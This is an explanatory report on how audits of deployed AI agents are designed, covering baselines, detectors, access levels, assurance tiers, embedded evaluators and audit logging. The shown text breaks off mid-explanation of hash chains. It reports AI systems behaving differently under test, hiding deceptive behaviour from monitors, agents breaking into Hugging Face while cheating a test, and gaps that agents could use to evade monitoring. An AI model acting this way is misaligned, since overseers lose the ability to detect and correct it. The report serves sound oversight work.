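# Auditing deployed AI systems for anomalous behaviour: how audits are designed and what they can detect

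## What is being audited, and what counts as anomalous?

An audit of a deployed AI system is a planned examination that tests stated claims about the system against evidence and reports a conclusion. These systems are usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue a piece of writing, which enables it to answer questions. Many are agents, meaning that the model can use other software to do things such as look up an account or send money. The same request can produce different answers, and users ask for things that no designer foresaw. Auditors therefore learn little about how a system will behave from reading its code, and have to observe what it does.

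The example deployment in this report is a hypothetical retailer's customer-service agent that handles 1,000,000 sessions a month, where a session is one conversation with one customer. The agent reads accounts, issues refunds and changes customer details such as delivery addresses. The retailer claims that the agent never refunds more than the customer paid. To check this claim, an auditor chooses a period, such as March, and obtains the log, the stored record of events in the system. She compares each refund with the original purchase and may also try some awkward requests on the live agent. She then reports whether the claim holds and how strongly the evidence supports her conclusion.

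*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an audit as a process in which "a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies, and claims" to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organization meets applicable standards. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verification, which confirms or refutes a particular claim, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. Verification alone can establish little, because a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release will pass. They therefore want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well. Their proposal covers developers of the most capable models and excludes firms that only deploy another company's model, like the retailer above, but the definition fits both.

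### How an audit differs from monitoring and testing

Monitoring is the continuing collection and checking of data about a system in use. A screen that counts refunds by the hour is monitoring, because it has no end date and produces no verdict. The field uses the term more loosely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, counts any measurement of a system that has entered at least partial operation as monitoring, which would include most audits. A participant in one of the workshops behind the report asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report lists this as an open question.

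Brundage and colleagues offer a workable division between auditing and monitoring. An audit reaches a conclusion under stated conditions, and monitoring checks for changes that would break those conditions. Without monitoring, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the operator swaps the model or rewrites its instructions, or if customers begin to use it differently.

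In pre-release evaluation, developers give a model prepared tasks in a controlled setting before it has real users. This shows a good deal about what the model can do, but it cannot reproduce the variety of real customers, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so they may behave differently once deployed. An incident investigation starts with a known harm and works back to its causes. If a customer proves that the agent sent her refund to a stranger, the investigators already know that something went wrong. Auditors often start without knowing whether anything has gone wrong. Finding no problem is a normal outcome of an audit, and the value of that finding depends on how thoroughly the auditors looked.

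### The system and the model inside it

Auditors examine the deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, memory and permissions, as it runs for real users or staff. Suppose a retailer's AI agent can only read customer accounts. If the model gets the refund policy wrong, the customer receives false information. Fortune reported such a case, in which Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that didn't exist. If the retailer adds only a refund tool, the same mistake leads the agent to pay out money. If the retailer then keeps the same tools but instructs the agent to settle every complaint within a single conversation, refunds may well rise, since paying is the quickest way to settle. The model is identical in all three versions, but an audit of any one of them is poor evidence about the others.

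Something close to this happened to Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In March and April 2026 users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works at a problem before it answers, from high to medium.
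- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have discarded old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Through a bug, the software discarded reasoning at every later turn as well, and the agent carried on with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep messages short. When engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

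By April 20 Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three. The API, which outside developers use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected. An auditor testing the models through the API in early April would presumably have found nothing wrong, while programmers using Claude Code were getting worse results from the same models. This account comes from Anthropic, which sells the models and so benefits from a finding that clears them. Willison (2026), an outside commentator, also blamed the surrounding software, but he was relying on the same account and had no separate evidence.

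Brundage and colleagues call the underlying mistake an abstraction error, in which the assessor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. In the example deployment, part of the remedy is for the auditor to start by recording which model version, instructions, tools and permissions were in use on the dates in question, because a claim about "the agent" in March may cover four or five different systems.

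### Three standards of normality

Behaviour is anomalous if it departs from a baseline, a written specification or what the people responsible intended. A baseline is the record of past behaviour that an auditor compares new behaviour with. Practice is unsettled. Rao and colleagues heard calls for agreed baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one participant found it unclear what anyone should do after finding an anomaly. Their report does not define an anomaly.

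Often the standards agree. A sudden run of refunds into one bank account departs from past behaviour, breaks the policy and goes against the retailer's wishes, so nobody needs to decide which standard is right. Cases where the standards disagree are harder to judge.

A customer writes in Basque, and the agent, which has never had a session in that language, answers correctly in Basque. Compared with the baseline, this is about as unusual as a session can be. It breaks no rule and the retailer is pleased with it, but a search for unusual sessions will still rank it near the top. A month of 1,000,000 sessions will contain many harmless firsts like this, so rarity is only a reason to look at a session.

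Now suppose that, since launch, the agent has changed delivery addresses for anyone who quotes an order number. The baseline then contains the fault, so comparing this month with last month will show no change. An auditor can find the fault by checking the agent's behaviour against a written specification, provided the specification requires an identity check. If its author forgot that requirement, the fault will be found only when someone asks what the retailer meant the agent to do.

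An agent can also follow the rules and still do something nobody wants. Suppose the retailer lets the agent refund up to $50 without approval, and the agent refunds $49 to everyone who complains. Each refund is within the rules. If the pattern appeared suddenly, comparing monthly totals with the baseline will reveal it. The comparison won't help if the pattern was there from the start, or if it grew slowly and the baseline shifted with it. Something similar may already have happened. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises a CNBC report of a customer-service AI that granted refunds, apparently because they brought positive reviews. This second-hand summary doesn't name the company, and it calls the refunds unauthorised, so that agent seems to have broken a rule as well.

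The documents an auditor checks answers against can themselves be wrong. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes an email that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap sent to a subscriber. Because of a typing error, the email gave a new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. When the customer queried the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it, and the company suspended the agent. An auditor who checked against the email would have marked the agent's answer correct, even though the company had meant something else.

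Intended purpose thus covers cases that the other two standards miss, but it is also the hardest to apply. It is mostly unwritten, and managers may disagree about it. It is also unclear whose purpose should count. Brundage and colleagues define unintended behaviour from the perspective of developers and users together, but a retailer and a customer who wants her money back intend different things. In practice the auditor has to get someone responsible to write the purpose down before she tests against it, and it then becomes a specification, with whatever gaps its author left. Auditors should state which standard each finding rests on, because "unusual" and "against policy" call for different responses, and an operator told only that behaviour is "anomalous" can't tell which is meant.

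### Monitoring beyond anomalies

Operators monitor for more than anomalies. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The last column applies them to the example deployment.

| Category | Guiding question | What the retailer might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of refunds that match the policy |
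| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed calls to the payment system |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers know that they are dealing with software |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to talk the agent into opening a stranger's account |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Whether the stored conversations satisfy privacy law |
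| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether wrong refusals fall more heavily on some groups of customers |

Anomaly hunting falls mainly under functionality, where the report places baselines and drift, and security, where it places deceptive behaviour. Much of what else an audit covers does not show up as an odd session. A retailer can break privacy law by keeping ordinary conversations for too long. Harm may also be spread over thousands of people and be invisible in any one case, a difficulty that Rao and colleagues take from earlier work on incident databases. For example, if the agent is slightly less generous to customers who write poor English, no single transcript (the full record of one session) will look wrong.

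The categories come from workshops and a literature review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 attendees at a larger session of the NIST AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250. Staff also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87, none released after June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into themes. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

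This method is good at showing what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how well any kind of monitoring works. The balance of topics also depends on the source. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share.

### Faults, rare misbehaviour and concealment

Within the search for anomalies, auditors look for three kinds of trouble, and a method that suits one can be nearly blind to another.

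Faults and drift tend to affect many sessions slightly. A fault is something broken, such as the Claude Code bug, and drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour. If the average refund in the example deployment rises from $18 to $21, each refund may still look normal, so an auditor who reads transcripts one by one could easily miss the change. Auditors need to compare totals and averages with a baseline, and even then ordinary variation can hide the change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that degraded its models' answers from August 2025, and the company at first had trouble distinguishing users' complaints from normal feedback. Often, nobody knows which answers were right, because checking them is slow or expensive.

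Suppose instead that the misbehaviour is rare, and the agent hands an account to an impostor in 100 of the month's 1,000,000 sessions. Anyone who read one of those transcripts would see the problem, but they make up only 0.01% of the total, too few to shift the averages. Finding them requires a detector, which is any rule, statistical test or model that flags sessions for review. A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector would flag 90 of the 100 real cases, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. The retailer's reviewers would then have 10,089 sessions to check, of which fewer than 1% involve an impostor.

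Deliberately concealed behaviour undermines both approaches. Someone may have built a model to misbehave only on a certain cue, or the model may behave well whenever detection seems likely. Rao and colleagues cite work describing the second possibility, and they list detecting deceptive behaviour among the barriers to security monitoring. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the study, calls methods for detecting such behaviour underexplored. Averages and detectors depend on the system leaving accurate traces of what it does, and live tests depend on it behaving the same way under test as in use. An auditor would therefore see normal logs and passed tests whether or not a well-hidden behaviour was present. She then needs other evidence, for instance from the model's internal workings, and whether she can get it depends on the access that the developer and the operator allow.

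## Who audits, with what access and how often?

Before an auditor looks at any evidence, she and the company agree on terms that determine much of what she can find. These terms cover the claim to test, the systems and dates to include, what she may see, when she will come back, who pays her and how much of her report the public can read. Much of the argument over AI audits in late 2026 was about these terms.

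### The claim and the scope

A useful claim is one that evidence can refute. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to refute, but a single excessive refund would disprove the retailer's claim that its agent never refunds more than the customer paid. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, so that they can't adjust the test to fit what they find. But they want auditors to be free to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. An auditor can do both by reporting the planned tests separately from whatever she pursued later.

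An accurate audit can still mislead if its scope is wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of the abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole by one part.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved of many products. Suppose the retailer's call-centre staff use a second version of the agent, which has no refund limit. An auditor who tests only the customer-facing version may correctly find that it never overpays, and managers may then assume the same of the staff version.

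Configuration drift makes a correct finding outdated, for instance when the retailer relaxes a filter after the audit or starts sending some customers to a cheaper model. An auditor can also test the wrong configuration from the start if she uses a practice copy of the system without checking that it matches the one customers use.

Tools that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A tool that looks up orders and a tool that changes addresses may each be harmless, but an agent with both can send someone's parcel to a stranger. Finally, a developer may guard its public service well but be careless with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

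Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole. For the retailer, a sensible start would be a list of every agent that can issue refunds. The retailer's auditor also depends on other people's work, because Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a firm that builds on another company's model fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

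The table applies the main kinds of access to the retailer's refund claim.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access: she sends inputs and reads outputs, and nothing more | Whether the agent promises an excessive refund in the conversations she tries | What it does in other conversations, and whether it really paid |
| Reasoning traces: the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether the agent appears to have misread the policy or ignored it | Whether the trace is complete and gives the real cause |
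| White-box access: the model's weights and its activations, the values it computes while processing an input | Whether the model's internals show signs of behaviour that her tests didn't bring out | How the retailer's instructions and tools change that behaviour |
| Company documents and interviews | Who approved the refund limit, which tests staff ran and which incidents they already knew about | Whether practice matches the documents, unless she has other evidence to compare them with |

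As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even with black-box access, an auditor who can switch off the filters around a model learns whether the good behaviour comes from the model or from the filters, and how badly the model could behave if the filters failed. With white-box access, she can experiment on the model as well as inspect it, for instance by training it a little further and seeing what changes. The retailer usually can't offer white-box access, because it rents its model from a developer that doesn't share the weights.

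Developers have reasons to refuse deep access, since weights and training methods are valuable secrets and some documents contain personal data or describe security measures. To address these concerns, auditors can work on company premises with company devices. They can also use a secure computing environment that stops them from taking secrets out and stops the company from watching the tests, since a company that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software of this kind from OpenMined, though only on small systems outside production.

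If a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In the retailer's case, an auditor who was refused the payment records would have to say that she could not confirm the refund claim. She should not rely on the agent's polite answers in chat instead.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to let readers tell them apart. The last column gives their January 2026 estimate of when each level would be feasible.

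| Level | Time and access | What an audit could establish | What it could miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, reasoning traces, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals | Already |
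| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training and testing logs, interviews across departments | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results; whether the tested model is the deployed one | Problems in parts not sampled; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, extensive monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception sophisticated enough to compromise the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
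| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows | Possibly late 2027 |

A level describes how much confidence a conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, when auditors begin trying to catch deception as well as error and carelessness. Up to AAL-2, they assume that the company isn't deceiving them.

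Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

There is little experience with the scheme. According to the paper, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. The authors considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so those rows of the table describe what they expect such audits to achieve. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would benefit from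 more demand for it.

The scheme's upper levels deal mainly with whether a company could deceive its auditor. This also limits the scheme's usefulness for anomalous behaviour, because an honest company may still not know what its model does in rare circumstances. The paper partly allows for this by having auditors at AAL-2 also investigate whether a model underperforms on purpose, and by noting that even at AAL-3 the best methods for making models pursue the goals their developers intend may have unknown weaknesses.

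### How often auditors come back

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments were one-off snapshots, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving the assessors access again. Outside assessors have returned more often since then. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess each developer as a whole periodically, instead of assessing a single model. METR lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March and May 2026, and two more that autumn. Four companies took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered one month.

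These are still snapshots, though there are now more of them. METR published the two autumn reviews on October 20 and November 5, and both dealt with an Anthropic report dated August. By the time the reviews came out, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had evaluated separately in September.

Brundage and colleagues suggest setting how often to audit each thing by how fast it changes. Governance and safety culture would get a deep review once or twice a year, a release or incident would trigger a separate review, and automated checks would run continuously on settings and outputs. Each of these schedules leaves gaps in coverage.

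Scheduled audits can miss faults that begin and end between audit dates. The Claude Code faults ran from March 4 to April 20, so an auditor who tested the product on March 1 and June 1 would presumably have found nothing wrong either time. To catch the faults, she would have needed to review the logs for the months in between.

An audit triggered by a change works only if someone recognises the change and reports it. The retailer would have to consider its new instructions important enough to mention to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should be to trigger an audit. A slow rise in the average refund might never trigger one.

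An audit triggered by an incident starts after the harm has happened, and the auditors may have little time. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated well below human researchers for judgment and reliability.

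Continuous checks avoid these delays, but they cover only the activity connected to them and the measures someone has chosen. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how OpenAI monitors the agents its own staff use. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from the more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. With the same coverage, the retailer's monitor would miss between 60,000 and 250,000 of its 1,000,000 monthly sessions, and a behaviour confined to those sessions would never raise an alert.

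Since no schedule is sufficient alone, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire. Each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and route of access that it covers. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would not be valid until someone had reviewed the change. This would at least warn customers that they were relying on an old result, provided the company recorded its own changes accurately.

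### Internal teams, hired auditors and regulators

The retailer's staff can open any log on any day and know which instructions changed last week, so they are likely to notice ordinary faults sooner than an outsider would. But they work for managers who want the agent to stay in service, and people who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work.

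The company being audited usually pays its outside auditors. Making the fee independent of the result only partly removes this conflict of interest, because an auditor may still hope for another contract or continued access. Financial auditing has repeatedly had this problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

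Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. One proposal for AI auditing suggests that a higher threshold may be necessary because there are so few leading AI developers. It would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, require waiting periods when people move between audit firms and AI developers, and separate audit work from consulting. It also calls for research on ways to pay auditors that don't rely on the audited company.

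Governments can use legal powers that private auditors lack, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could recruit enough specialists or keep up with new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, roughly as in US financial auditing, where an oversight board sets standards and inspects the accounting firms. Some government testing depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British testing bodies as voluntary.

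Public authorities can act without that consent after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may uncover documents that no voluntary assessor would see, but it can take years and concerns harm already done.

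### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work temporarily inside a developer and use some of its systems. The METR and Redwood exercise at OpenAI was also a trial of this arrangement. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the exercise ran from July 21 to August 11, and that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

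METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or get around security limits. OpenAI later told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the repairs. Their findings cover the monitoring system through July 21. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, so the summary they published on October 22 described an older configuration.

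In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and passages of OpenAI's announcement that the commentator Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

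| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give this away | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, including failures that existing monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
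| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI; a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

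Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, stressed how much say OpenAI keeps over staff and scope.

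OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. But the critics have good evidence from one assessor, Transluce, that the promise has not been kept. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access as it goes along, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

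The claims an audit tests matter as much as the access auditors get. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's team will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records over four months, which is close to the evidence that AAL-2 calls for. But an AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions, whereas Apollo's four questions cover only how models behave and whether anyone could detect that behaviour.

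Anthropic has promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but its choice of evaluator caused a dispute. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

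A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. Brundage and colleagues propose separating audit work from consulting, which also counts against Accenture. It is unknown whether the partnership would soften Accenture's findings, but readers of a favourable report would have reason to wonder whether it had. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding and reporting remain unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

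An auditor that refuses payment can still depend on the company it audits. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace. It needs OpenAI's approval for its embedded staff and for any additional access, and if it hopes to return in 2027, it also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Accenture may see more, but it may also have a stronger financial reason to be lenient. Avoiding both problems would require funding from elsewhere and a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw.

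### The report

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and exclusions, its assurance level, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The audited company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft without influencing the conclusions, and its objections should be recorded. The company's board gets the full report, but the public may get a shortened version. Readers of that version need to know whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

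In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page internal report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. The Straits Times reports that the researchers expected more transparency in future.

The November agreements are better in this respect. Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will list which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and will send its full findings to a safety committee of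 the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee could learn of problems in those models that are never made public.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require providers of those systems to carry out their own post-market monitoring. They will have to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness, so the retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside the rule. An outside auditor could use the data to test a claim, but Article 72 does not require the provider to hire one.

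In autumn 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other major developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of independent external auditors. ITPro reports that OpenAI cites its commitments under the accord as one reason for its four agreements. But the accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

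## What records does an audit need?

An auditor who arrives in June can study a customer's March session with a retailer's AI agent only if someone stored a record of it, however much access she has. Repeating the customer's request won't recreate the session, because the model may answer differently and the retailer may have changed the agent since. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, sets a useful test for the record. A regulator or the system's provider should be able to use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to check that it matched the version put on the market and kept to its intended purpose.

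### One refund, entry by entry

Suppose on March 14 a customer asks the retailer's agent for a refund on a leaking kettle. The table shows the log of that session and, for each entry, the question an auditor couldn't answer without it.

| Time | Entry | Contents | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Identity | Account 88213, logged in with a password | Was this the account's owner? |
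| 14:02:07 | Configuration | Exact model version and settings; instructions, version 31; refund filter, version 7 | Which agent made the decision, and would a test today examine the same one? |
| 14:02:07 | Permissions | May read orders; may refund up to $50 without approval | Did the agent stay within its authority? |
| 14:02:31 | Input | Customer reports a leak and wants her money back for order 5521 | Did she ask for a refund at all? |
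| 14:02:33 | Reasoning trace | The policy allows refunds within 30 days; the price needs checking | Did the agent appear to misread the policy? |
| 14:02:34 | Tool call | Look up order 5521 | Did the agent check the price before paying? |
| 14:02:34 | Tool result | $38 paid on March 2 | If the refund was wrong, was the order data wrong too? |
| 14:02:36 | Tool call | Refund $38 to the original card | How much did the agent try to pay, and to whom? |
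| 14:02:36 | Filter decision | Allowed | Did the filter run? |
| 14:02:38 | Tool result | $38 paid, with a payment reference | Did any money move? |
| 14:02:40 | Output | Agent confirms a refund of $38 | Did the customer receive accurate information? |

Every entry also needs a session number, so the auditor can match refunds to conversations, and a time, so she can tell whether the agent looked up the price before or after it paid the refund. If a manager approves a larger refund, the log should identify that manager.

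The configuration entry is easy to get wrong. "Version 31" is useful only if the retailer kept the text of that version and changed the number with every edit. The entry also needs the model's settings and instructions, since a log that gave only the model's name would not have shown the lower reasoning setting or the new instruction that caused two of the three Claude Code faults. A retailer that rents its model may also request it by a general name, which the developer can later point to a newer version, so the log should record the version that produced each response.

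Some developers supply only a summary of the reasoning trace, or none. Even a full trace may not give the real cause of a decision, but an auditor can compare it with the other log entries. If the trace includes a reference to checking the price but the log contains no lookup, either the agent or the log is faulty.

Omissions are harder to record than actions. The draft from CEN counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. If the agent changes a delivery address without checking the customer's identity, the missing check would count. Ordinary logging software only records things that happen, so it would miss this unless the retailer had programmed it to look for skipped checks.

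### Joining records from several agents and services

A larger retailer might have one agent talk to the customer, a second decide on refunds, and an outside payment company move the money. Each would keep its own log, and the auditor would have to combine them.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes widely used formats for recording how requests move between services. The basic unit is a span, which records one operation and its start and end times. When a customer's request arrives, the first service creates a trace number and includes it in every request it sends to another service. Each service writes that number on its spans, along with the number of the span that called it. The auditor gathers all the spans with the same trace number and links each one to its caller to reconstruct the session as a tree.

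OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to the model itself. In the kettle case, the top span would be the workflow, followed by the customer-facing agent and then the refund agent. Below the refund agent would be one tool span for the price lookup and another for the payment. OpenTelemetry also defines fields for the agent's instructions and any documents it retrieved.

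Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software records tool definitions only if the operator opts in. These definitions include the description that explains to the model what each tool is for. If a programmer rewrote the description of a refund tool and the agent began issuing more refunds, an auditor without the definitions would see the increase but not its cause.

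The conventions are also unfinished. In April 2026 the page on agent spans still had the status "Development", and the software vendor OpenObserve advises treating the agent fields as provisional. According to Greptime (2026), another vendor, every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the AI conventions. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, but OpenTelemetry tells makers of software built on release 1.36 or earlier not to switch versions by default. Two services at the same retailer can therefore record the same fact under different names, and an auditor who searches only for the new name will miss sessions from the older service.

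Traces break in other ways too. If the payment company ignores the retailer's trace number, the auditor has to match refunds by amount and time, and she can't tell apart two $38 refunds made in the same second. A shared payment reference would solve this. A refund that waits overnight for a manager may begin a new trace in the morning, with no link to the first. Some activity is never traced. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that employees use AI services through personal accounts and devices, where the employer can't see them.

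Even a complete trace may not show which agent acted. If the customer-facing agent and the call-centre agent share a login to the payment system, the payment log shows the same name for both, although only one has a refund limit. An agent identifier labels one particular agent, or one running copy of it. To be useful in an audit, it should let auditors find the agent's configuration and the person or company the agent acted for.

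Rao and colleagues found that agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. They cite a proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol for letting a program act on a person's behalf, so that agents have their own credentials. Such credentials would suit the refund agent, which has to log in before it can pay. They help less when an agent's output is ordinary text, such as an email to a supplier. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text as AI-generated, could be used instead, but Rao and colleagues also cite Chan and colleagues, who note that hostile users can easily remove them.

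### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of its mistakes, even without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent told to free disk space might delete old logs. Separate software should therefore record messages and tool calls as they pass through it, and the agent should not have permission to change or delete the log entries.

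The auditor should also prefer the record kept by the service that carried out the action. The payment company's entry for a $38 refund is much stronger evidence than the agent's message saying it made the refund, which is weak evidence because the agent wrote it.

The retailer's staff may have more reason than the agent to alter the log, especially just before an audit. Immediately copying each entry to storage controlled by another organisation makes tampering harder. The logging software can also fail. A 2025 draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, circulated in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, includes a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies.

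### How a hash chain works

A hash chain lets an auditor detect later changes to a log. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

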